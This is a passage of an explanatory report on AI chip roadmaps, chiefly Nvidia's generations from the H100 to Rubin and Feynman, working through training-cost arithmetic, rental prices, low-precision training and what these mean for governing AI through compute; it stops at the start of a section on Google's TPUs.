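# AI chip roadmaps and what they mean for governing compute

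## What an AI chip roadmap is and how chips set the cost of training

An AI chip roadmap sets out which accelerators a chip designer plans to release over the next few years, when, and with what specifications. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic used in AI models. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are the best-known kinds. Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which are available to any buyer. Google, Amazon and some other companies design custom chips, mainly for their own data centres.

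Roadmaps matter outside the chip industry because the accelerators available in a given year largely determine how much it costs to train an AI model and how large the training run can be. Governments have also started to regulate AI through these chips. The United States limits exports of accelerators based on their specifications, and some laws set requirements for models trained with more than a given amount of computation. Researchers have also proposed building controls into the chips themselves. People who write or study such rules need some idea of which chips will exist in two or three years and what their specifications mean in practice.

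### What an accelerator does

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To run the network, a computer multiplies inputs by the weights in big blocks and adds up the results. To train it, the computer repeats this on a huge body of text or images, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. An ordinary processor works through one complicated list of instructions quickly. An accelerator gives up much of the ordinary processor's flexibility in exchange for thousands of arithmetic units that work side by side.

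*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a hundred commercial accelerators, from chips that use less than a watt to detect a spoken wake word to data-centre systems that draw several kilowatts. Compute governance, the use of computing power ("compute") to govern AI, concerns only the data-centre end of that range.

People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s. FLOP measures the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip in operations per second. The speed on a specification sheet is a peak that the chip would reach only if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time.

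That peak depends on the number format, or how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so the chip can do more operations per second, but with coarser rounding. Analysts still use Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as a yardstick, and often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for users of its computing cluster, lists the top version of the chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Reuther and colleagues note that recent AMD and Nvidia chips also support 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. Part of the speed-up from one generation to the next may therefore come from shorter numbers, which helps only if the model still trains well with them.

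Both H100 figures are also "with sparsity", and the values without it are half as large. With sparsity, the hardware skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version works only if two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Developers do not usually train large models under that restriction, so the appropriate figure for training is the dense one, which assumes no skipping and is about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The sparse and dense figures are easy to confuse because 1,979 trillion is both the sparse peak at 16 bits and the dense peak at 8 bits.

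Other specifications describe how fast data can reach the arithmetic units. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, from which it can read 3.35 terabytes per second. Its datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) gives 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink, the connection to other chips in the same server, and a maximum power draw of 700 watts. The datasheet also includes earlier, rounder figures for speed and memory, such as 3 terabytes per second. Announced specifications can change by about a tenth before they are final. The name "H100" also covers a version that Nvidia sells on a standard plug-in card, which draws half the power and reaches about three quarters of the speed.

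### What a training run costs

Two lines of arithmetic connect these specifications to money:

chip-hours = training FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that a real run achieves, is always well below 100% because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work, and because some chips break down.

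Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a figure some laws also use as a threshold. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s (16-bit, dense). At 40% utilisation, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million. On 100,000 chips, it takes 694 hours, or about 29 days.

The number of chips affects the time but not the cost, as long as utilisation does not fall. With 50,000 chips, the same run takes 58 days and still costs 139 million dollars. Utilisation affects both time and cost. At 30% instead of 40%, the cost rises to 185 million dollars. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve the cost. Putting the sparse figure into the formula would also halve the calculated cost, but would not change the actual cost.

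The 40% and the $2 are both assumptions. The 40% is within the range that developers have reported for large runs, but $2 is low for late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) has an index of one-year H100 contracts, based on monthly surveys of more than 100 market participants. The index was $1.70 an hour in October 2025, passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 by March. Later readings are mostly higher. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported $3.28 in early September on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, up from $2.69 a month before. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median advertised price that differs by 79 cents. The most recent figure, $2.95, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as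 B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date | Type of price | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | 1.70 | $118 million |
| Assumed in the example | | 2.00 | $139 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | $163 million |
| Early September 2026 | Ornn index (정) | 3.28 | $228 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $190 million |
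| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $245 million |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | 2.95 | $205 million |

These prices measure different things, so the table is not a clean time series. None of them shows what a leading AI company pays. SemiAnalysis explains that most rental business is done through privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and that AI labs sign for four or five years and for tens of thousands of chips at once. Advertised prices can stay flat for months and then jump. Still, the example run would have cost more in November 2026 than a year earlier on the same chip, which was by then four years old.

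According to SemiAnalysis, the common view before late 2025 was that H100 rents would fall considerably as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. Demand for AI services grew faster than supply, and rents rose instead. The trend may not last. Towards the end of 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A better chip does not automatically make training cheaper for those who rent. In late November the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as an H100. At those prices, the B200 must do more than 3.2 times as much useful work per hour as an H100 for a training run to cost less on it.

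Buying chips takes far more money up front than renting them. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from the GPU rental company Spheron, put the purchase price at $25,000 to $35,000 per card in July 2026. At that price, a developer who wants 100,000 cards needs $2.5 to $3.5 billion before paying for servers, buildings, networks or electricity. The $139 million figure is the cost of renting that many cards for a month, and it leaves out staff, data, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that precede a large run.

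*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, training compute therefore grew about 16-fold and performance per dollar at most twofold. Most of the remaining factor of eight came from developers spending more on larger clusters. Because a roadmap's specifications cover only the smaller part of this growth, forecasters also need to know how many chips factories will produce.

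### Memory and interconnect

Utilisation depends partly on memory, because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Accelerators like the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and perform 989 trillion operations per second, so it has to do about 295 operations for every byte it reads to keep all its arithmetic units busy.

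Memory bandwidth usually isn't a problem when the chip multiplies two large matrices, because it can use each number many times once it has fetched it. It is a much bigger problem when the chip multiplies a matrix by a single vector. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used for only one multiplication and one addition. At one operation per byte, the H100 can manage at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of its peak, and adding arithmetic units would not help. Reuther and colleagues observe that generative AI has shifted the balance towards this second kind of work, which is why designers now put so much emphasis on memory bandwidth. Matrix-vector multiplication dominates when a model generates text one piece at a time. It is also part of training when developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates long answers and is updated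 based on their scores.

Memory size matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which hold the weight itself, the correction to it and the running averages that the training method keeps. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 H100s, not counting the data being processed.

The chips therefore have to share the model and constantly exchange intermediate results over the interconnect. NVLink moves data at roughly a quarter of the speed of the H100's memory, and the network between servers is typically many times slower than NVLink. Reuther and colleagues point out that large training runs are synchronous. The chips have to exchange results at each step before continuing, so one slow link or faulty chip can hold up thousands of others.

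A roadmap that gives only FLOP/s can be quite misleading about the cost of training. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds, six for arithmetic and four for communication. A new chip with twice the FLOP/s but the same links cuts the arithmetic to three seconds and the step to seven. Training then runs 1.4 times as fast, not twice as fast, and if the arithmetic units are fully busy during the arithmetic, utilisation drops from 60% to 43%. In practice, engineers overlap arithmetic and communication as far as they can, which reduces the loss.

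### From design to volume production

Chip designers rarely publish their internal schedules, so the durations here are rules of thumb for a leading accelerator. Real projects can miss them by many months.

An AI chip takes about three to four years to go from first plans to deliveries in quantity. Architects spend the first six months to a year deciding which number formats the chip will support, how much memory it will have, which manufacturing process it will use and how many dies (pieces of silicon) will go into one package. They have to guess what kinds of models people will be training when the chip comes out. Engineers then need one to two years to turn the plan into detailed circuits, test those circuits in simulation, and lay them out for the chosen manufacturing process. The layout follows the rules of that process, so switching to another one means redoing much of the work. This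 stage ends with tape-out, when the designer hands the finished design to the manufacturer.

The first samples come back three to five months later. Engineers test them for another six months to a year, and if they find a serious fault, the manufacturer has to make a corrected version, which can easily add three to six months. Volume production then starts, and each wafer (the silicon disc that holds many dies) spends three months or more in the factory. The processor dies and memory are then joined into one accelerator, a step called advanced packaging, before more testing and assembly into servers. Output typically grows over several quarters.

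Tape-out has to happen roughly a year before volume deliveries, so the designers of a chip due in two years have about a year left and have probably been working on it for at least that long. By this point the process, approximate die size, memory type and number formats are largely fixed, and suppliers of memory and packaging are planning around them. The delivery date can still slip, and the designer can still adjust the clock speed and power limit, switch off some of the arithmetic units so that more of the imperfect dies are usable, choose how many chips go into a server, and set the price.

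A roadmap is a fairly good guide to what a chip will be two years out, but a weaker guide to when it will arrive and in what numbers. Quantities depend on suppliers' capacity, and in early 2026 SemiAnalysis listed TSMC's most advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among the inputs in short supply. If a government today required a new security circuit in all accelerators, the first chips designed with it would probably reach customers in about three years. Any faster measure would have to work through software or firmware on existing chips.

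### The case for compute governance

Compute governance means tracking, allocating or limiting computing power in order to govern AI. Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities make the general case for it by comparing compute with the other things AI development needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, which is why the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Skilled people are hard to govern because they have civil liberties and their talent is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects, and the authors argue that four properties make them easier to govern.

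Large amounts of compute are *detectable*. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 100,000 chips in the example above would draw about 128 megawatts, before counting cooling and networks. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. There are surely more now, but each still needs permits and a very large power connection. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Even if a data centre is found, outsiders still can't tell from its location what its computers are doing.

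Compute is *excludable* as well: whoever holds the chips can cut off a user, and two users cannot have the same chip-hour.

Computing power is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Sastry and colleagues write that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That seems a little optimistic, since the H100 has three different peak speeds, all of them correct. A rule has to state the number format and whether the speed is for dense or sparse operations, or companies will choose whichever figure suits them.

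Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and TSMC did about 90% of advanced contract chip manufacturing in 2020, with Samsung doing the rest. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on. The Nvidia figure leaves out custom chips such as Google's TPUs, so a regulator would have to deal with more designers than it implies. Avoiding the dominant manufacturers is harder but possible. The Chinese company SMIC makes Huawei's recent Ascend accelerators, as Reuther and colleagues note.

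Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use compute to govern AI: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who could train advanced AI and who is doing so. For example, an American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and their total capacity (President Trump revoked it in January 2025). An international registry of AI chips would go further. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, for example by subsidising it for academics or defensive research, or by speeding up or slowing down AI development as a whole. Enforcement means using the chips to stop violations of a rule. One idea is to use the interconnect bottleneck as a policy tool, by physically limiting the networking between chips so that nobody can join too many of them into one machine. Another is to make large training runs impossible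 unless several parties agree to them.

These ideas are at very different stages of development, and the authors disagree about which would be desirable. They warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs them.

The main doubt about governing AI through compute is that compute is an imperfect measure of what an AI system can do, which is what people worry about. Sastry and colleagues accept this and call training compute "only a high-level proxy" for capability. Scaling laws, which link more compute to better models, predict a model's average error in guessing the next word, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether it can do a particular task. A narrow model, such as one for military use, might be dangerous with very little compute. Changes that take little compute can also alter what a model does after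 training, and running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The authors defend compute limits on the grounds that compute is one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact "all else equal". That is plausible for two models trained in the same year with similar methods, but much less so for models several years apart, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. New chips add a separate problem by making training cheaper. If a future generation cut the cost of 10^26 FLOP from $139 million to $14 million, many more developers could afford a run that size, and a limit meant for a handful of companies would start to apply to them too.

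## Nvidia's yearly chip generations, from Hopper to Feynman

Nvidia sells most of the AI accelerators available on the open market, so its roadmap is the best guide to how fast training could get cheaper. Until 2023, the company released a new data-centre design roughly every two years. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* traces the move to a yearly schedule to an October 2023 investor presentation. In June 2024, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, promised yearly upgrades on stage (King and Savov, 2024, *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*). Customers wanted the dates early because they have to arrange land, power and cooling years before the chips arrive.

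Nvidia names its generations after scientists. Hopper, from 2022, includes the H100, the H200 with more memory, and the H20, a slower version for China. Blackwell followed with the B200, Rubin came in 2026, and Feynman is due in 2028. In the years between, Nvidia sells an "Ultra" upgrade of the same design. The B300 is Blackwell Ultra, and Rubin Ultra is due in 2027.

### Specifications

The table gives speeds in petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), or thousands of trillions of operations per second, without sparsity unless marked. The H100 column follows Nvidia's datasheet. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia publishes totals for a board with eight GPUs, so the table shows one-eighth of each total. The Rubin speeds come from Nvidia's current product page.

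| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2022 | March 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| First sales or plan | Late 2022 | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 | August to October 2026 | 2027 (announced) | 2028 (announced) |
| 16-bit PFLOP/s | 0.99 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 | Not published | Not published |
| 8-bit PFLOP/s | 1.98 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 | Not published | Not published |
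| 4-bit PFLOP/s | No 4-bit format | 9 | 13.5 | 35 | 100 (announced, probably sparse) | Not published |
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB | 270 GB | 288 GB | 1,000 GB (announced) | Custom HBM (announced) |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 32 TB/s (announced) | Not published |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,000–1,200 W | 1,100–1,400 W | 2,300 W (reported) | Not published | Not published |
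| Price | $26,000–30,000 | About $37,000 | About $42,000 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The power figures are ranges because Nvidia sells each Blackwell chip in more than one version. Verda, a cloud company, lists 1,000 and 1,100 watts for the server versions, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 1,200 and 1,400 watts. The versions in Nvidia's large racks are also about 10% faster, which is why many articles put the B200 at 10 PFLOP/s and the B300 at 15.

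Nvidia publishes no price list. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of chip sales, estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The two Blackwell prices in the table are for the rack versions and are inferred from Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar ratios.

Nvidia usually advertises Rubin's 4-bit speed as 50 PFLOP/s, but a footnote on its product page says this is the sparse figure and gives 35 as the dense one. At the launch in January 2026, the company promised five times Blackwell's speed for running models and 3.5 times for training, as Tom's Hardware reported. The fivefold figure comes from dividing Rubin's sparse 50 by Blackwell's dense 10. Blackwell's sparse peak is 20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, so the gain is 2.5-fold if both speeds are sparse and 3.5-fold if both are dense.

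### Where the gain from H100 to Rubin comes from

How much faster Rubin is than the H100 depends on which speeds one compares.

| Comparison | H100 (PFLOP/s) | Rubin (PFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 | 17.5 | 9 |
| Shortest format of each chip, dense | 1.98 (8-bit) | 35 (4-bit) | 18 |
| H100 at 16 bits, dense, against Rubin's advertised peak | 0.99 | 50 (4-bit, sparse) | 51 |

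The fourfold gain in 16-bit speed comes almost entirely from extra transistors. An H100 has 80 billion on a single die. Nvidia gives 208 billion for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin, each split across two dies in one package. The transistor count therefore grew 4.2-fold from the H100 to Rubin, slightly more than 16-bit speed did.

A factor of two in that growth comes from putting two dies in a package. This makes each GPU faster but takes twice as much silicon, so it does little to lower the cost of an operation. The other factor of 2.1 comes from fitting more transistors on each die: 80 billion on the H100, 104 billion on Blackwell and 168 billion on Rubin. Blackwell's dies use nearly the same manufacturing process as the H100, and the larger jump came when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process for Rubin. Fitting more transistors on a die can make computation cheaper, although wafers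 on a newer process also cost more.

Nvidia got the rest of the gain by devoting much of the new silicon to low-precision arithmetic. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of an H100 but multiplies Rubin's by 4.4, and going to 4 bits doubles Rubin's speed again. A developer who still trains in 16-bit numbers therefore gets fairly little out of Rubin.

Memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, from 3.35 to 19.2 terabytes per second. It grew more than 16-bit speed but less than 8-bit speed, so a Rubin GPU has to do about 910 8-bit operations for every byte it reads to stay fully busy, compared with about 590 for an H100. The extra bandwidth does little for ordinary training but makes text generation much faster. If the weights also shrink from 16 to 4 bits, the chip can read the whole model up to 23 times as fast.

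### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Low-precision numbers are harder to use for training than for running a finished model, because each training step changes the weights only slightly and coarse rounding can erase the change. Developers therefore keep a more precise master copy of the weights and use low-precision numbers only for the large matrix multiplications.

Eight-bit training works at large scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, mostly in 8-bit numbers, according to its technical report (December 2024). The company first trained two smaller models in both 8-bit and higher precision, and the error of the 8-bit runs stayed within 0.25% of the error at higher precision. In DeepSeek-V3, it kept some sensitive parts, including the attention calculation, at higher precision.

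There is less evidence for 4-bit training, and much of it comes from Nvidia. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor that fits those values to the block's range. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits, although its error in predicting text was about 1.5% higher. The run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 in the earlier example. Nvidia has since used the format for larger models in its Nemotron 3 family. The leading AI companies rarely disclose which formats they train in, so it is hard to know how widely 4-bit training is used.

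Even where 4-bit training works, it can't reach the full 35 PFLOP/s because some layers have to stay in longer formats. Suppose nine tenths of the operations run in 4 bits and a tenth in 16 bits. The 16-bit tenth takes nearly as long as the rest, because Rubin is almost nine times slower at 16 bits, and the effective peak drops from 35 to about 20 PFLOP/s. If the nine tenths run in 8 bits instead, the effective peak is 13 PFLOP/s. Switching from 8 to 4 bits therefore speeds up training by half, although the peak on the specification sheet doubles. A forecast of training costs that assumes Rubin is 18 times as fast as an H100 is almost certainly too optimistic, and a ratio between 4 and 9 is safer for now.

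### From chips to racks

In the Hopper generation, the usual product was a server with eight GPUs linked by NVLink. With Blackwell, Nvidia started selling a whole rack, the NVL72, in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Software can treat the 72 GPUs much like one very large accelerator. The links inside one rack use about 5,000 copper cables totaling two miles, according to Lockwood, an engineer who publishes notes on supercomputers. Rubin uses the same rack design, which Nvidia calls Oberon.

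A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-weight model that filled 200 H100s, with some room left for the data. Every GPU in the rack can reach every other at NVLink speed. Keeping the model in one rack doesn't change a chip's FLOP/s, but it can raise utilisation considerably, particularly for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network and so move a lot of data between chips.

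Selling racks also changes what buyers compare. Networking, cooling, power per rack and software now determine how much useful work an operator gets for its money, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Racks also make it easier for a government to know where the chips are. The GPUs in one Rubin rack can draw up to 166 kilowatts, at the reported 2,300 watts each, and the rack needs liquid cooling, so it is much harder to hide or resell quietly than a box of cards.

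Counting the chips has become harder, though, because Nvidia has changed what it means by a GPU. With Blackwell it counted packages, so a rack with 72 packages and 144 dies was an NVL72. In March 2025 it switched to counting dies, and the Rubin rack, which also has 72 packages, became the NVL144, the name used in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages, and the rack was an NVL72 again. The Next Platform described Nvidia as "confusing itself and more than a few customers".

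Nvidia has reused the old names for different systems. "NVL144" now means a planned rack, Kyber, with 144 packages. "NVL576" meant a single Kyber rack with 144 packages of four dies each in 2025, but in 2026 it means eight Oberon racks with a total of 576 packages. GPU counts that combine press releases from different years can easily be off by a factor of two, or by a factor of four for the NVL576.

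A count of GPUs means little without the name of the chip, the definition of a GPU and the number format. In one announced project, Nvidia is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. If each die counted as a GPU, the total would be 55,000. The 27,500 GPUs are equivalent to about 243,000 H100s by 8-bit speed, but about 111,000 by 16-bit speed.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

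Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. It measures performance as US export rules do, by total processing performance, which is peak operations per second times the bit length of the number format. By this measure, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years. That is faster than the doubling every two to two and a half years that Sastry and colleagues cite, and faster than the 30% a year that Epoch AI earlier found for leading chips.

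Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. Until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s, it rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A yearly roadmap doesn't produce yearly savings, because the savings come when a new generation makes up most purchases.

At the end of 2025, B200-class chips offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as H100s, and the B300 offered 2.33 times as much. The B300 leads the B200 only because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. It costs more than the B200 and runs at the same speed in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, so developers who train in those formats get only about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar from a B300, less than they would get from a B200.

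Epoch AI uses peak speeds and the price of the accelerator without its server, so its ratios don't translate directly into the cost of a training run. They also differ from the ratios in rental prices. In late November 2026, a B200 rented for 3.2 times as much as an H100, but its peak speed is only 2.3 times as high in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so renters paid about 40% more per peak operation. That premium makes sense only if they use the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, or if its larger memory and faster links keep it much busier.

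Rubin isn't in Epoch AI's data yet. Its total processing performance is 2.3 times that of the B300's rack version, so by this measure it is better value than the B300 at any price below about $98,000. Prices may not stay well under that. Rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

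Gains in energy efficiency also depend on which number formats are compared. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (October 2024) put the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Four more years of 40% growth would take that to about 5.4 trillion. Rubin reaches about 1.7 trillion if its maximum power is 2,300 watts, as Tom's Hardware reported, which is less than the 2.25 trillion of the 1,000-watt B200. At 8 bits, Rubin performs 2.7 times as many operations per watt as the H100, a gain of 28% a year. The gain exceeds 40% a year only if Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is compared with the H100's 8-bit arithmetic.

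The 2,300 watts may overstate what the chip normally draws. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt data centre contains 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which leaves 2,500 watts per GPU to power everything at the site, including processors, networks and cooling. Nvidia puts the site's speed at 700,000 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision and 160,000 PFLOP/s at 16-bit. H100 servers drawing 100 megawatts reach about 155,000 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision and 78,000 at 16-bit. By this comparison, the same amount of power supports 4.5 times as much 8-bit computation and twice as much 16-bit computation as it did in 2022.

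Nvidia's own claims are much larger. It says that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, and generate text at a tenth of the cost. The training claim is a projection for a model with 10 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times that of the rack version of the B200 at both 8 and 4 bits. Using a quarter as many GPUs would therefore also require slightly better utilisation, which the faster links make plausible. At 16 bits, Rubin's peak speed is only 1.6 times as high, so the claim would fail. Each Rubin GPU presumably costs more than a Blackwell GPU, so using a quarter as many would cut the cost by less than three quarters.

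The tenfold saving applies to one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and to what Nvidia calls "highly interactive" use, where fast memory and links help most. It does not apply to the cost of training. Huang has been fairly open about this kind of calculation. When he advertised savings of 98% in 2024, he called it "CEO math, which is not accurate, but it is correct".

### The roadmap as a forecast

| Product | Nvidia's date | What happened |
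|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | 2024, announced in March 2024 | Volume sales from late 2024, about a quarter late |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 2025, announced in June 2024 | Sales from mid-2025 |
| Rubin | 2026, announced in June 2024 | Shipped in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Rubin CPX, a chip for long inputs | End of 2026, announced in September 2025 | Missing from the March 2026 roadmap |
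| Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks | 2027, announced in March 2025 | Reported slip of Kyber to 2028, which Nvidia denies |
| Feynman | 2028, announced in March 2025 | Still planned for 2028 |

A design flaw caused the Blackwell delay. In August 2024, after press reports of a problem, Nvidia told investors that it had changed one of the masks, the templates used to print the circuits, because too few of the chips worked. It moved the start of volume production to the quarter running from November 2024 through January 2025. Huang later said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. Buyers spent $7.7 billion on the rack version in the last quarter of 2024 and $19.8 billion in the next quarter, according to Epoch AI's data. The delay of about three months was at the low end of the usual range for correcting a chip.

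Rubin arrived in the year Nvidia had named more than two years earlier, and its arithmetic speed was also close to plan. In 2025 Nvidia announced 1.2 million trillion 8-bit operations per second for a full rack, and the current figure is 1.26 million trillion. The figure for memory bandwidth changed much more. Nvidia first announced 13 terabytes per second, then raised the target to 22 to catch up with AMD's competing chip. This required memory speeds well above the industry standard, which Nvidia requested from memory makers, but SemiAnalysis expected the first chips to reach only about 20. Nvidia's product page now gives 19.2. It also lists an NVLink speed of 3 terabytes per second, down from 3.6 in the version of the page that Wccftech reproduced. Export rules or forecasts based on memory bandwidth or NVLink speed would have had to accommodate changes of 15 to 70 per cent within two years,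 while those based on peak FLOP/s would have needed little adjustment.

By December 2026 Rubin was shipping in large numbers. In its results of 17 November, Nvidia confirmed that the Rubin rack had shipped and said "our roadmap is on track". Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, nearly a fifth of data-centre revenue. Racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. The largest cloud companies took about a month to bring the racks into production, half as long as with Blackwell, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). In *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, published on 1 December, Martin (2026) still expected Rubin to supply a significant part of Nvidia's revenue for the second half of its financial year.

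Nvidia calls this the fastest production ramp in its history, but it hasn't disclosed how many racks it shipped or at what price. The $20 billion could be 330,000 GPUs at $60,000 each or 200,000 at $100,000, but both prices are guesses.

Rubin Ultra is in more doubt. Nvidia planned to put four dies in each package and 144 packages in the new Kyber rack. Kyber connects the packages through a midplane, a large circuit board that the computing and switching trays plug into from either side. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000 of them. The midplane has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, and its copper lines are at most 0.025 millimetres wide.

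On 6 July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturers were struggling to make this board and that Kyber would be delayed by more than a year, to 2028. According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, which relayed the details, Nvidia had designed a stopgap of two Oberon racks back to back but dropped it when cloud companies objected to the odd layout and extra maintenance. Nvidia had also cancelled the four-die chip and kept a two-die version with about half the performance.

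Nvidia denied the delay within days and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Huang repeated in mid-July that the roadmap was intact but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). On the November earnings call, Nvidia still scheduled Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

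Nvidia and SemiAnalysis could both be right, since a smaller Rubin Ultra in the existing racks would still be a Rubin Ultra in 2027. But it would have half the announced speed of 100 PFLOP/s, which is no faster than the 50 PFLOP/s Nvidia already advertises for Rubin, so most of the improvement over Rubin would have to come from memory. A rack with 72 such chips would have a quarter of the speed planned for Kyber. A forecaster who expected speed per GPU to double in 2027 would then be a year or more too early, even if Nvidia met every date on its roadmap.

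Nvidia has announced stacked dies, custom memory and optical links between racks for Feynman. The Next Platform expects those links to join up to 1,152 GPUs into one system. SemiAnalysis considers optical links the weak point of the eight-rack NVL576 and expects the system to arrive late or only in small numbers.

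## Google's TPUs and their sale to other AI companies

Google has used optical links to join thousands of its accelerators, called TPUs, since 2020, and Nvidia plans to join its racks that way in 2028. For most of their history, Google ran TPUs only in its own data centres, and other companies could rent time on them but not buy them. By late 2026 Google was also selling them, which makes the TPU partly a merchant chip and changes what outsiders can learn about it.

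### From one inference chip to four systems

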